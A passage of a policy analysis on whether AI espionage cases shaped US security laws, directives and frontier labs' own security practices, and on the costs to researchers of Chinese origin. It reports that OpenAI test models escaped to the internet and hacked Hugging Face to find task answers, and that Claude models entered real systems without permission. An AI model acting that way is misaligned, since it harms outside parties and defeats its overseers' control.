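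The version that became law on 18 December 2025, section 6601 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), is much closer to the senators' bill. It requires the NSA to publish guidance on defending AI from theft by hostile states. The guidance must identify vulnerabilities, the parts of the supply chain that would help an adversary most, and ways to detect attacks and recover from them. The NSA may work with companies "on a voluntary basis".

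Congress left out both the question of which security levels need government involvement and the description of a government project, and it set no deadline for the guidance. The stand-alone House bill, the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025), had not passed as of January 2026, when AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, collected its text and still listed it as proposed.

Congress could have ordered a study of a government-run AI project without committing to the project, but the law it passed didn't require the study. Congress may have had procedural reasons, and the NSA could still study the idea on its own. Even so, it is hard to argue that the cases had persuaded Congress that only the government could protect AI secrets.

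In July 2025, the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, in which it told agencies to work with leading developers to protect their technology from hackers and insider threats. The mention of insiders fits the Ding case, but the companies had already promised to guard against insiders two years earlier. The plan focused mainly on American leadership in AI, and its security proposals again depended on cooperation.

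### Two directives in June 2026

After the jury's verdict in January 2026, advocates of government protection could cite a conviction for economic espionage. Trump issued two directives on AI that June, while the conviction still stood.

The first, an executive order of 2 June, set up a voluntary framework for releasing frontier models securely. The broader policy behind it includes protecting American intellectual property from theft, according to Mayer Brown's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026). But most of the order is about cybersecurity. It asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess a frontier model before releasing it, as Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*. Earlier agreements gave a government standards agency access to new models from Anthropic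 and OpenAI but didn't cover every frontier company, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

The models' new capabilities better explain the order. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) explained in its summary that the models can find unknown software flaws, write working exploits and carry out complex attacks with little human help. Those capabilities would be a reason to test a model before its release even if no spies were trying to steal it.

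The second directive, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), is more relevant to espionage. It replaced Biden's 2024 memorandum and is mainly meant to get AI to soldiers and intelligence officers faster. In one paragraph, it gave the NSA and other agencies 120 days, until early October, to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to help secure the most advanced AI.

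Under these partnerships, agencies may share threat intelligence, join companies in testing their defences, help vet staff, and strengthen the physical and digital security of data centres. They may also pay for security research that companies can't do alone and offer the kind of technical support defence contractors get. This is most of what Ladish and RAND thought labs would need from government, and help with vetting could address the kind of insider threat that Ding posed. But the only example of an attack in the paragraph describing these partnerships is distillation.

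In the memorandum, Trump directed agencies to try to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, one of which is that no company should be able to disable an AI system the military depends on. The memorandum includes no penalty for poor security. A lab is therefore more likely to lose a contract under it for restricting the government's use of its model than for letting a spy copy the model.

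*U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) interprets the two directives as a turn towards a more "custodial" attitude to AI. That fairly describes the testing framework, but the approach to protecting secrets changed less, since the 2024 memorandum had also relied on warnings and cooperation. The public text doesn't establish why the White House acted, because the memorandum also called for a classified annex, which could discuss cases unknown outside government.

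### What witnesses told Congress

Ding's case has come up in Congress. Between the verdict and the acquittal, former CIA officer Tom Lyons told the Senate Judiciary Committee that a Google engineer had stolen AI secrets for China and used them to build a company, according to Fox News' *Ex-CIA officer warns China using ‘largest intelligence apparatus in the world’*. He said that if a foreign military were operating on American soil, "we would not ask our companies to fund their own defense".

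This is the plainest form of the argument for government protection. But Lyons's account of the case went beyond the evidence, since the prosecution's argument was about what Ding planned to do with the files. Senators would have had little reason to doubt the testimony while the espionage convictions stood.

Other hearings relied less on the case. In May 2025, before the trial, Representative Darrell Issa told a House Judiciary hearing that China's speed in AI came partly from intellectual property theft, reverse engineering and evasion of export controls (The Washington Times, 2025). *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (Magnier, 2026) reported that witnesses before the House's China committee in June 2026 said decades of technology theft had strengthened Beijing, while others cautioned against broad anti-China measures.

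On 21 July 2026, the House Intelligence Committee held a hearing on threats to the United States 25 years after the September 11 attacks. Frank Cilluffo, a former homeland security official, said that Chinese intelligence would now be looking at "frontier model companies". H.R. McMaster, national security adviser in Trump's first term, said counterintelligence had fallen far behind because, after 2001, counterterrorism drew resources away from tracking Chinese efforts to place spies and researchers in American companies.

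Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) mentions neither Ding nor the OpenAI breach in its account of the hearing. Its examples are distillation and the theft of data on military aircraft. McMaster's explanation doesn't depend on a theft from an AI lab either. If counterintelligence has been short of resources for two decades, a former official would ask for more even without the Ding case.

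### Chinese models and runaway agents

Two other developments worried Congress more than the theft cases did. One was the success of Chinese models. In a joint report in November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the China committee found that Chinese models anyone can download perform nearly as well as the most advanced models, cost less, and are already widely used across the American economy. The chairmen compared the models to equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which American phone carriers kept buying for years after a congressional warning in 2012.

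This would be a reason to act even if no Chinese company had copied anything, because cheap, capable models can create dependence however their makers developed them. The committees also recommend sharing threat information and punishing illicit distillation, but distillation is a different problem from an employee stealing files.

AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, also began breaking into outside systems. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, announced that a suspected AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI acknowledged that the agent was its own. OpenAI had been testing models on a cybersecurity task. The models used a previously unknown flaw in OpenAI's infrastructure to reach the internet, then hacked Hugging Face to look for the answers.

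In August, 29 members of the House sent Sam Altman 23 questions about the incident in a letter published by the office of Rep. Casar (2026). They called for hearings, a full investigation and federal guardrails. In a follow-up in September, Casar (2026) wrote that about 1,200 agents had coordinated on an improvised message board and some 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI's security systems had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, but the tests continued. Casar called OpenAI's reply "insufficient".

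In 2024, after the Times's story, five senators sent OpenAI twelve questions, only one of which was about theft. Letters are a crude measure of concern, but the agents plainly made a stronger impression than the 2023 hacker had. By December 2026, House Democrats were planning investigations and new regulation because of the agents' hacks, while Republicans complained that the government wasn't enforcing existing laws, according to *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026).

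The agents also changed the argument for government involvement. The espionage cases gave the government a reason to protect labs from theft, but the danger at Hugging Face came from the lab, which is a reason to protect everyone else. Some of the same measures could serve both purposes. For example, a network isolated well enough to keep a spy from taking the weights out would also make it harder for an agent to get out. Congress could therefore end up requiring parts of state-grade security for reasons that have little to do with spying.

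The June directives came out six weeks before the Hugging Face announcement, so the break-ins could not have caused them, but may have led to later government actions.

### From August to December 2026

In August 2026, the Senate Intelligence Committee approved a bill that would turn some of this cooperation into a formal programme. The NSA would run a three-year pilot to share intelligence and threat information with frontier AI developers, according to the committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The NSA would also provide a test-bed where outside researchers could study AI security and test models before release. The bill would create a counterintelligence office for the Commerce Department, whose staff had been investigating Megaspeed. It still had to pass the full Senate and the House. The committee cites no theft in its explanation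 of these sections.

DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the NSA has a leading part in the government's voluntary testing programme and wants access to "all" AI models. The agency's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part. Agencies that want early access to powerful models have a reason to build close relationships with labs even if they aren't worried about spies.

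On 4 October, Trump announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, the Washington Examiner reported. OpenAI had found the recorder in its conference room four days earlier, but the public didn't hear about it until 13 October. Officials might have known, since the FBI was investigating. Clayton's role is weak evidence that espionage prompted the task force, because an intelligence chief would also suit one concerned with what the models can do.

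On 8 December, the NSA said in a statement that foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting" AI companies' models, research and people, and that it was working with the labs to defend them. In *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*, Lotz (2026) put the statement in the context of the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive. The reporter made that connection, and the published passages of the statement name no company, theft or country. The collaboration is probably the one Trump ordered in June, months before the scandal and the arrest at OpenAI.

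The NSA seems to have had a more immediate reason to speak. Two days earlier, Reuters had reported that the agency was considering sweeping restrictions on AI research into cryptography, the mathematics behind codes, and that labs had paused such research under NSA pressure. According to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026), which carries a later Reuters story, the possible rules include:

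- government security clearances for people doing sensitive cryptography research with AI
- limits on commercial users' ability to find weaknesses in codes with AI
- a first look for the NSA at any significant code-breaking result

The NSA replied that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports". It did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their research, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*.

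### How strong is the causal link?

The table applies the same questions to each measure and to the July hearing. "The cases" means Ding's theft and the 2023 OpenAI breach unless the table names another.

| Measure | Demand on labs | Cites the cases? | Do the dates fit? | Stronger rival cause | Causal link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company commitments, July 2023 | Voluntary | No | No, too early | General concern about powerful models | None |
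| Biden's order, October 2023 | Compulsory reporting, revoked in 2025 | No | No, too early | The same | None |
| Biden's memorandum, October 2024 | Voluntary; warnings for labs | None known | Yes, but planned in 2023 | The 2023 order | Weak |
| Commission's call for an AGI programme, November 2024 | None; advice to Congress | None known | Yes | Race with China | Weak |
| Playbook bill, June 2025 | None; not passed | No | Yes | DeepSeek | Weak |
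| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Voluntary | None known | Yes | Race with China | Weak |
| NSA guidance law, December 2025 | Voluntary; binds only the NSA | No | Yes | Same as the playbook bill | Weak |
| Trump's order, June 2026 | Voluntary testing | None known | Yes | Models' hacking ability | Weak |
| Trump's memorandum, June 2026 | Voluntary partnerships | No | Yes | Military use of AI; distillation | Weak |
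| House Intelligence hearing, July 2026 | None | Not in the press account | Yes | Distillation; neglected counterintelligence | Weak |
| Senate pilot, August 2026 | Voluntary; not yet law in August | No | Yes | Distillation; models' hacking ability | Weak |
| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | Not established | None known | Yes | Agent break-ins | Unclear |
| NSA's work with labs, December 2026 | Voluntary, by the NSA's account | No | Yes | The June memorandum | Weak; later cases may have added urgency |

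The October 2026 sanctions on five firms connected to Ding have a strong causal link to his case, because the State Department named his theft as the reason. But they punish foreign companies and impose no requirements on American labs.

The cases may still have had some effect. A staff member drafting a bill may have read about Ding without mentioning him, and a conviction may have made a sceptical colleague easier to persuade. Such influence leaves little trace, so it shouldn't be ruled out. It is defensible to say that the cases made an existing policy easier to justify. Showing that they caused the policy would require evidence that the government would have done less without them, and the public record contains very little.

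A comparison with quantum computing also suggests that the effect was not large. Recent executive orders on the technology directed the FBI and the intelligence agencies to protect American quantum research from foreign spies. Defense One notes that the White House has not set up an equivalent counterintelligence framework for AI. If well-known theft cases drove such measures, AI would probably have come first, because no quantum case has been nearly as publicized as Ding's.

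### Threat language and exceptional measures

In the terms of securitization theory, Congress and the White House have accepted the claim that foreign states threaten AI labs. Both parties repeat it, a law requires the NSA to act on it, and Trump kept Biden's policy of helping labs while discarding many of his other policies. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* that agencies are under orders to guard frontier models and data centres from foreign adversaries.

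The government already shares intelligence with defence contractors and publishes security advice for all sorts of companies, so offering the same to AI labs extends normal policy. Since the cases became public, it has not adopted exceptional measures such as requiring labs to reach a particular security level, vet their researchers or keep their weights on an isolated network. Help with vetting comes closest, but a company can refuse it.

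The administration's chip policy also suggests that it doesn't put the danger above all other concerns. At the July hearing, Ben Buchanan, who had advised the Biden White House on AI, criticized the current administration's recent moves to ease restrictions on exports of advanced chips to China. A government that thought a Chinese advance in AI threatened the country's survival would be unlikely to make the necessary chips easier to buy.

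The line between help and compulsion isn't always clear, because a company that sells to the government or needs its goodwill may find a voluntary request hard to refuse. If Reuters is right that labs stopped some research under NSA pressure, the agency has already restricted their work without a law or a published order.

Clearances for cryptographers would go further, because they would let the government decide who may do a kind of research inside a private company. Aschenbrenner wanted this sort of measure for AGI. But the reason for the clearances would be the damage that AI could do to the codes protecting banks, governments and everyone else, and the NSA would have that reason even without the Ding case.

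## How have the labs changed their own security?

No American law sets a security level for AI labs, so each lab decides how well to protect its secrets. Changes in hiring are the easiest for outsiders to see.

### Former spies on the payroll

Anthropic hired nine people for counterintelligence jobs in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 up to mid-November, Ma reported. OpenAI hired nine in 2025 and 22 in 2026, and Nvidia hired 16 in 2026. Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000 a year. The most senior corporate security chiefs can earn $1 million to $4 million including stock, according to *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu.

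Reuters compiled the figures from Revelio Labs, a company that tracks workforce data. Ma doesn't explain which jobs Revelio counts as counterintelligence, and the category could be broad. OpenAI's advertisement for a senior global security investigator covers threats from employees, outside attackers and suppliers, while Anthropic's threat-intelligence engineer would track hacking groups. If Revelio counts both, its figures include work other than looking for spies on the staff. Anthropic has also been growing, so it would probably have hired more security people even if its worries had stayed the same.

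The job advertisements are better evidence that the work has changed. In early 2024, OpenAI advertised for an insider-risk investigator with at least three years' experience and offered $140,000 to $275,000. Huxiu reports that by November 2026 the company was asking for eight years' experience and a US government security clearance, and offering a base salary of $230,400 to $500,000.

Both labs have also recruited former national security officials to senior roles. OpenAI put Paul Nakasone on its board in 2024, and in August 2025 it made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its head of corporate security. In 2025 Anthropic set up a national security advisory council whose members include David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, and Dave Luber, a former cybersecurity director of the NSA.

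OpenAI has hired from the CIA, according to a Financial Times investigation summarised in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic has hired former intelligence staff for "internal risk" jobs, which involve watching its own employees. The newspaper relied on a person familiar with each company's plans.

### Tents and turnstiles

In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had restricted which employees could learn about new models and algorithms, a practice it called "tenting". Staff had to check that a colleague was allowed to know about a project before discussing it. OpenAI had also moved some of its technology onto isolated computers and put fingerprint scanners on some rooms.

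Constantin reports that by November 2026, OpenAI's offices had "tented spaces" and turnstiles, and its public and private meeting rooms were in separate areas with different access rules. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building that other staff can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

Tenting is an early form of the compartments that RAND recommends for algorithmic secrets. If it had covered the staff forum, it would probably have reduced what the 2023 hacker could read. But it is less useful against an employee who can get into a room where secrets are discussed. OpenAI found the recorder in its executive conference room more than a year after the Financial Times described the new rules.

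### The attackers Anthropic leaves out

Anthropic has published more about its security than most labs. In September 2023, it introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The policy originally matched more capable models with stricter sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic first applied the third level, ASL-3, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). ASL-3 is different from RAND's SL3, despite the similar name.

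In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed ten controls that protect the weights of ASL-3 models. For example, the network limits how fast data can leave, which makes copying several terabytes slower and easier to notice. A second employee must approve any request for access to the weights. Staff computers run only approved software, and users of privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour.

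Anthropic designed these protections to stop criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. The standard expressly leaves out:

- state-sponsored programmes that target Anthropic specifically, for example through new kinds of attack or by compromising an insider
- about ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing that can develop attacks using unknown software flaws
- "sophisticated insiders"

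The last term is confusing because Anthropic defines it by access rather than skill. It means anyone who has standing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The standard would therefore not cover an engineer as careless as Linwei Ding if his job gave him such access.

Anthropic widened this exclusion on 14 May 2025, the same month it activated ASL-3. Previously it had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In the policy's changelog, Anthropic explained that the standard was mainly meant to stop large numbers of people from using an unguarded model to make weapons, and that this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (talking a model out of its safeguards) than through theft. It added that few employees would be capable of stealing a model.

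This is a reasonable argument about weapons, but it doesn't address the loss of a technological lead, the harm people usually use the espionage cases to illustrate. Despite the exclusion, Anthropic told the Financial Times that it vets staff strictly and monitors them for insider risk. But it doesn't promise in its published standard that these measures would stop a determined employee.

### From a promise to a recommendation

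Anthropic promised in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It dropped that unilateral promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, recommends state-grade security, "roughly in line with RAND SL4", for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological weapons or that could automate AI research. But the policy presents this as a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following it alone. If one careful company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

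That is close to Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument that no lab wants to slow down first. Anthropic does promise to slow down under some conditions. For example, if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay its own work until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises to match competitors' safety measures if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has made that case.

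Google DeepMind also uses RAND's scale. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommends that developers reach level 2 for models that could give substantial help with chemical or biological weapons, level 3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and level 4 for models that could automate it. The framework doesn't show which level Google itself has reached. Like Anthropic, Google warns that one company's precautions will achieve much less if others don't take them.

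### Making the top level available

Lisa Thiergart leads the SL5 Task Force with Philip Reiner, chief executive of the Institute for Security and Technology, the non-profit that hosts the project. The group has grown from about 40 people in May 2025 to about 50. The institute's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists its members by role. They work in two tracks, one for decision-makers from AI labs, government, data centres and chip suppliers, and the other for engineers and researchers who work on the security of machines, networks, software, supply chains and staff.

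According to the Institute for Security and Technology, the aim is for an American lab to be able to have SL5 working three to six months after deciding it needs it. IFP, an American think tank, explains that this approach lets a lab develop the tools for strong security now without deploying them all, avoiding the full loss of speed until its models are dangerous enough to justify it.

That works well for software, which a lab can write and leave switched off, but less well for buildings. A lab can't add walls and shielded rooms to a data centre in three months, so it has to pay part of the cost years before anyone decides to use the option.

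The task force has therefore started with the parts that take longest. The first version of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) appeared in March and has 43 controls, mostly for facilities, hardware and the workforce. It adapts a catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies already use, which should make it easier for government and industry to work from the same document. The target date is 2028 or 2029. In May 2025, Thiergart spoke of making SL5 available within three years, so 2029 would be a modest delay.

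A standard is progress, but it is still a plan. The published material doesn't identify any lab that has adopted it.

### How far are they from state-grade security?

In August 2026, Anthropic wrote that no frontier developer, itself included, could yet protect its weights from sophisticated insiders or from states using new chains of unknown software flaws, according to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic can't inspect its rivals' defences, so its claim about them is an informed guess. Its admission about itself is stronger evidence, because a company has little to gain from exaggerating its own weakness. For security reasons, the report also left out Anthropic's caveats about six of its ten controls, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how well those controls work.

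Anthropic expects the problem to get harder. It is adding computing sites run by suppliers whose security varies, and attackers' tools are improving faster than defences. It also thinks that blocking distillation and checking customers more carefully will make stealing the weights more attractive by comparison.

Outside assessments are mostly informed guesses. In her May 2025 talk, *Security*, Thiergart estimated that most frontier labs were finishing RAND's level 2 and moving into level 3, that the most advanced were perhaps starting on parts of level 4, and that some labs were much further behind. She said researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops, which level 3 would rule out. Her estimate is close to the one Jeffrey Ladish made in early 2024, so the labs may not have improved much in between. Neither estimate is precise enough to show a small change, though.

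An incident in 2026 shows that Anthropic still had trouble stopping people much less capable than spies. Contractors at companies that label data for it exploited a flaw to get an access key, which let them use models outside their assigned work. They could use one of these, the restricted model Mythos Preview, for about two weeks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April and shut off the access within 90 minutes. Nobody took model weights or customer data, but Anthropic's own monitoring apparently hadn't alerted it.

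The clearest evidence of movement towards the top security levels is in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that the company calls ambitious but achievable. The table lists the goals most relevant to theft and tampering as of 19 October 2026.

| Goal | Target date | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen internal systems in many areas | 1 July 2027 | Under way; Anthropic has added goals for data-centre and platform security |
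| Record all critical AI development and use AI to search the records for threats | 1 January 2027 | Not yet due |
| Build a small prototype of research under extreme security | 30 September 2026, moved from 15 May | Largely complete, but without matching physical security |
| Build a way to check that answers come from the right weights | 30 September 2026 | Complete |

The third goal is relevant to how much state-grade security would slow a lab down. Anthropic has been running work in prototype environments to measure the lost productivity, and the results could eventually replace the guesses that Aschenbrenner and Ladish had to use. Its October update includes no figure.

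In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that early discussions had left it "skeptical" that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October, it planned to put some systems that run models into isolated environments "in the near future". The two statements are compatible, because isolating systems that run models is easier than isolating the researchers who build the next model.

The bigger worry is that, if Anthropic is right about its models, they may reach the level that calls for state-grade security before any lab has it. Anthropic thinks its models could plausibly automate the work of large, top-tier research teams, including AI researchers, as soon as early 2027. Its own policy recommends SL4 at roughly that level of capability. Early 2027 is months before Anthropic's target for strengthening its systems, and at least a year before the task force's target for SL5.

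### Why did the labs move?

The espionage cases can't explain why this work began. Anthropic published its first policy three months before Google discovered Ding's main uploads. By October 2024, two years before OpenAI found the recorder, Anthropic was planning or already had a structured insider-threat programme, decoy model weights to catch intruders and regular sweeps for listening devices. It could have had the Ding indictment in mind by then, but its policy changelog doesn't mention him or any other thief.

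The cases from autumn 2026 also came too late to explain much of that year's hiring. The public learned of the OpenAI recorder in mid-October and of the Nvidia affair in November. Reuters published Revelio's count on 12 November, about four weeks after the first of these disclosures, and recruiting someone usually takes longer than that. The scandals may do more to explain why newspapers started counting these hires.

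The labs may have been responding to incidents the public hasn't heard about. IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026) reports that the New York Times, using court records and more than 20 interviews, found that foreign spies were targeting AI companies more often and more aggressively. The threat came from China, Russia, Gulf states and corporate competitors. The newspaper also reported that the Trump administration had disbanded a joint Justice and Commerce Department strike force against technology theft. That would give companies another reason to hire their own investigators, even with the NSA offering help.

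Commercial rivalry explains the access rules at least as well. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI had sped up its restrictions after DeepSeek released a competing model that January. OpenAI said DeepSeek had used distillation to copy its own model. Tenting doesn't stop distillation, but it keeps unreleased methods away from competitors of any nationality. ASL-3 also fits the commercial explanation, since it covers corporate espionage but not espionage by states.

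Government contracts could explain some of the senior appointments. Intelligence Online's *Ruée du secteur de l'IA vers les anciens du renseignement* (2026) links the labs' rush to hire former intelligence officials with their hopes of winning work from the Pentagon and intelligence agencies as their valuations come under pressure. Anthropic already supplies versions of Claude on secret and top-secret government networks. A former CIA deputy director on an advisory council can help with such customers as well as with security. Government contracts are a less convincing explanation for hiring an investigator who reads access logs.

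Investors have made the labs say more about the threat. In the filing for its November 2026 share sale, Anthropic wrote that people had sought jobs there under false identities, and warned that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure staff. The statement about false identities is more credible than a press release because companies can be sued for misleading investors. But some of those applicants may only have wanted a salary, and companies have a legal incentive to list every risk they can think of. The filing also can't explain policies that Anthropic adopted years earlier.

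The labs' own models have become another reason to tighten security. Anthropic announced a new security effort on 31 August 2026, after Claude models got into real computer systems without permission during tests (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). It plans to keep a record of its AI development to reveal suspicious behaviour by insiders, "both human and AI". Anthropic would therefore have a reason to build some of its insider defences even if no employee ever stole anything.

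## Who bears the cost of treating labs as security sites?

Much of state-grade security consists of vetting, watching or excluding people. Employees born abroad, particularly those from China, would bear the most direct burden. The public might also learn less about what labs are doing and have less say over it.

### The China Initiative

The United States has already run a large campaign against Chinese technology theft. Attorney General Jeff Sessions announced the China Initiative in 2018 to stop "Chinese economic espionage". According to *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022), in practice it mostly targeted academics of Chinese origin, often for failing to disclose links with Chinese institutions when they applied for federal grants. The paper reports that about 150 scientists were openly investigated and two dozen were charged.

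Anming Hu, a nanotechnologist at the University of Tennessee, was the twelfth professor of Chinese origin or descent charged under the Initiative and the first to go to trial, CSET notes. FBI agents began investigating him in 2018 because they suspected him of economic espionage and of secretly joining a Chinese state programme that recruits researchers abroad. Both suspicions proved unfounded, Thomas reported in *Judge Acquits Nanotechnologist as Pressure Mounts on DOJ China Initiative* (2021), but the investigation continued. Prosecutors charged Hu with wire fraud and making false statements because he had not disclosed paid work for Beijing University of Technology while doing research for NASA. Congress bars NASA from funding collaborations with China.

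The jury deadlocked in June 2021, and Judge Thomas Varlan acquitted Hu that September. Some university and NASA documents suggested that the ban did not cover university staff. Hu had also told his NASA contacts about his collaborations in China, but they and university officials had deleted the references to this work from his application. Varlan concluded that prosecutors could not prove an intent to deceive. He added that Hu had not cheated NASA of anything of value, since he did the research it paid for.

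Hu, a Canadian citizen, could not renew his permission to work in the United States after his arrest, so the university dismissed him in October 2020, eight months before the trial.

Physics World's *Survey finds a third of Chinese scientists in the US feel unwelcome* reports that the Justice Department ended the China Initiative in early 2022, citing "perceptions" that it unfairly painted people of Chinese origin as disloyal. An attempt in Congress to revive it failed in January 2026, according to Chemistry World's *Bid to resurrect US government’s controversial ‘China Initiative’ fails*.

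Judges acquitted Hu, and acquitted Linwei Ding of some charges, because they found too little evidence of intent. Ding still stands convicted of theft, whereas nobody showed that Hu had stolen anything. The investigation of Ding began with copied files, but investigators first suspected Hu because of his ties to China and kept looking until they found something to charge. A programme that screens AI researchers for foreign ties could easily repeat that mistake.

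### What the campaign did to scientists

Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had received federal grants, 45 per cent wanted to avoid applying for more. Most of those avoiding grants feared legal liability for mistakes on forms, which is close to what had happened to Hu. Yet 89 per cent of all respondents wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

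These percentages are probably too high. The respondents were not a random sample, and according to the paper, the sample's likely biases exaggerate the Initiative's harm. The Initiative also wasn't the only cause of the fear. When asked why they felt unsafe, 67 per cent cited government investigations and 65 per cent cited anti-Asian hate and violence.

There is also some evidence that scientists changed their behaviour. Departures of China-born scientists rose by 75 per cent after 2018, and two-thirds of them went to China, according to the published study, as summarised by SCCEI, a Stanford centre that studies China's economy. But the number returning to China had already been growing for years as Chinese universities offered better pay and jobs, so the Initiative can't explain the whole increase. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* examined investigations by the National Institutes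 of Health, the main American funder of medical research, and found that scientists who had previously worked with Chinese colleagues published less in the life sciences afterwards, and that their work had less impact.

All this evidence comes from universities, where researchers depend on federal grants. Lab employees don't, so some of these fears would not apply to them. But they would have other fears, because a lab that requires vetting can end someone's job without charging them with anything.

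### Would another country have led to charges?

Before the trial, the judge in Ding's case said he "can't shake the feeling" that Ding would not have been charged if another country had been involved, Law360 reported. This was a suspicion rather than a finding, and the prosecution of Anthony Levandowski over Google's self-driving secrets is some evidence against it, because it shows that prosecutors also charge engineers who leave for American companies. The suspicion is more plausible for the espionage charges, which later failed.

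Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the claim about excluded jurors of Chinese descent, finding that the prosecutors had given credible, race-neutral reasons for removing them, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer convicted of economic espionage loses bid* (2026). The finding deserves some weight because Chhabria had openly doubted the prosecutors' motives. But it covers only jury selection and doesn't address their reasons for bringing the case.

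Defendants who say they were singled out for their national origin rarely get a satisfying answer from the courts. In *United States v. Yu*, a man convicted of possessing a trade secret argued that investigators had treated him more harshly because he came from China. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction. Defendants generally need evidence that the government spared similar people of other origins, and the government holds most of that evidence.

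### How much American AI depends on people from China

The best figures come from counting researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and using the country of their first degree as a rough guide to origin. By this measure, people educated in China made up 27 per cent of top researchers at American institutions in 2019, according to *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025). The figure was 38 per cent in 2022, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* found that the share rose by another four percentage points between 2022 and 2025, although its sample was much larger than those in the earlier counts.

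These are not counts of Chinese citizens. Some of the researchers have become Americans, and a rule based on citizenship would not exclude them.

So far, the researchers who were already in the United States have mostly stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang followed up on 100 who worked there in 2019 and found that 87 were still there in 2025 and only ten had gone to work in China. One of the ten, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot AI, one of the companies that Anthropic accuses of distilling its models. Ding's company, by comparison, never seems to have built anything. Nothing suggests that suspicion drove Yang out, but his career shows how much a single departure can matter.

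The larger loss may be researchers who never come to the United States. The share of elite researchers from China who work in China rose from 57 per cent in 2022 to 69 per cent in 2025, which the Carnegie Endowment attributes to China's growing AI industry and tighter American visa rules. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that China has introduced a visa for scientists and offers foreign researchers generous grants, while the Trump administration has made it harder for companies to hire from abroad. The flow still favours the United States. For every researcher of American origin working in China, 30 of Chinese origin work in America, down from 46 in 2022.

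### Nationality or access?

The arrest of the Saudi engineer accused of bugging OpenAI's conference room revived demands that labs hire Americans. Palmer Luckey, who runs the weapons maker Anduril, and the investor Shaun Maguire made this demand the day after the charge became public, according to Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026), which quotes the Washington Post. Some OpenAI employees discussed whether the government would now press the company not to hire foreigners. Six months earlier, Katrina Mulligan, of OpenAI's national security team, had called foreign staff a "national strategic asset" and proposed a faster route to citizenship for them. She estimated that only half of the world's top 300 AI researchers were American.

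A lab can't simply adopt the policy Luckey and Maguire want. Federal and California law stop OpenAI from refusing to employ people because of their nationality, according to *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*, The Star's reprint of the New York Times's 2024 story about the breach. But federal law allows an employer to insist on citizenship when a law, regulation or government contract requires it. The government could therefore remove much of this protection without repealing it, by requiring clearances for ordinary research jobs.

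According to IANS's *Chinese Access to US Labs Draws Senate Scrutiny* (2026), Republican senators Tom Cotton and Mike Lee have introduced the GATE Act, which would limit access to the government's own national laboratories for people from adversarial countries. The senators cite more than 5,000 visits by Chinese nationals in the 2025 fiscal year, but that figure doesn't show how many visitors took anything.

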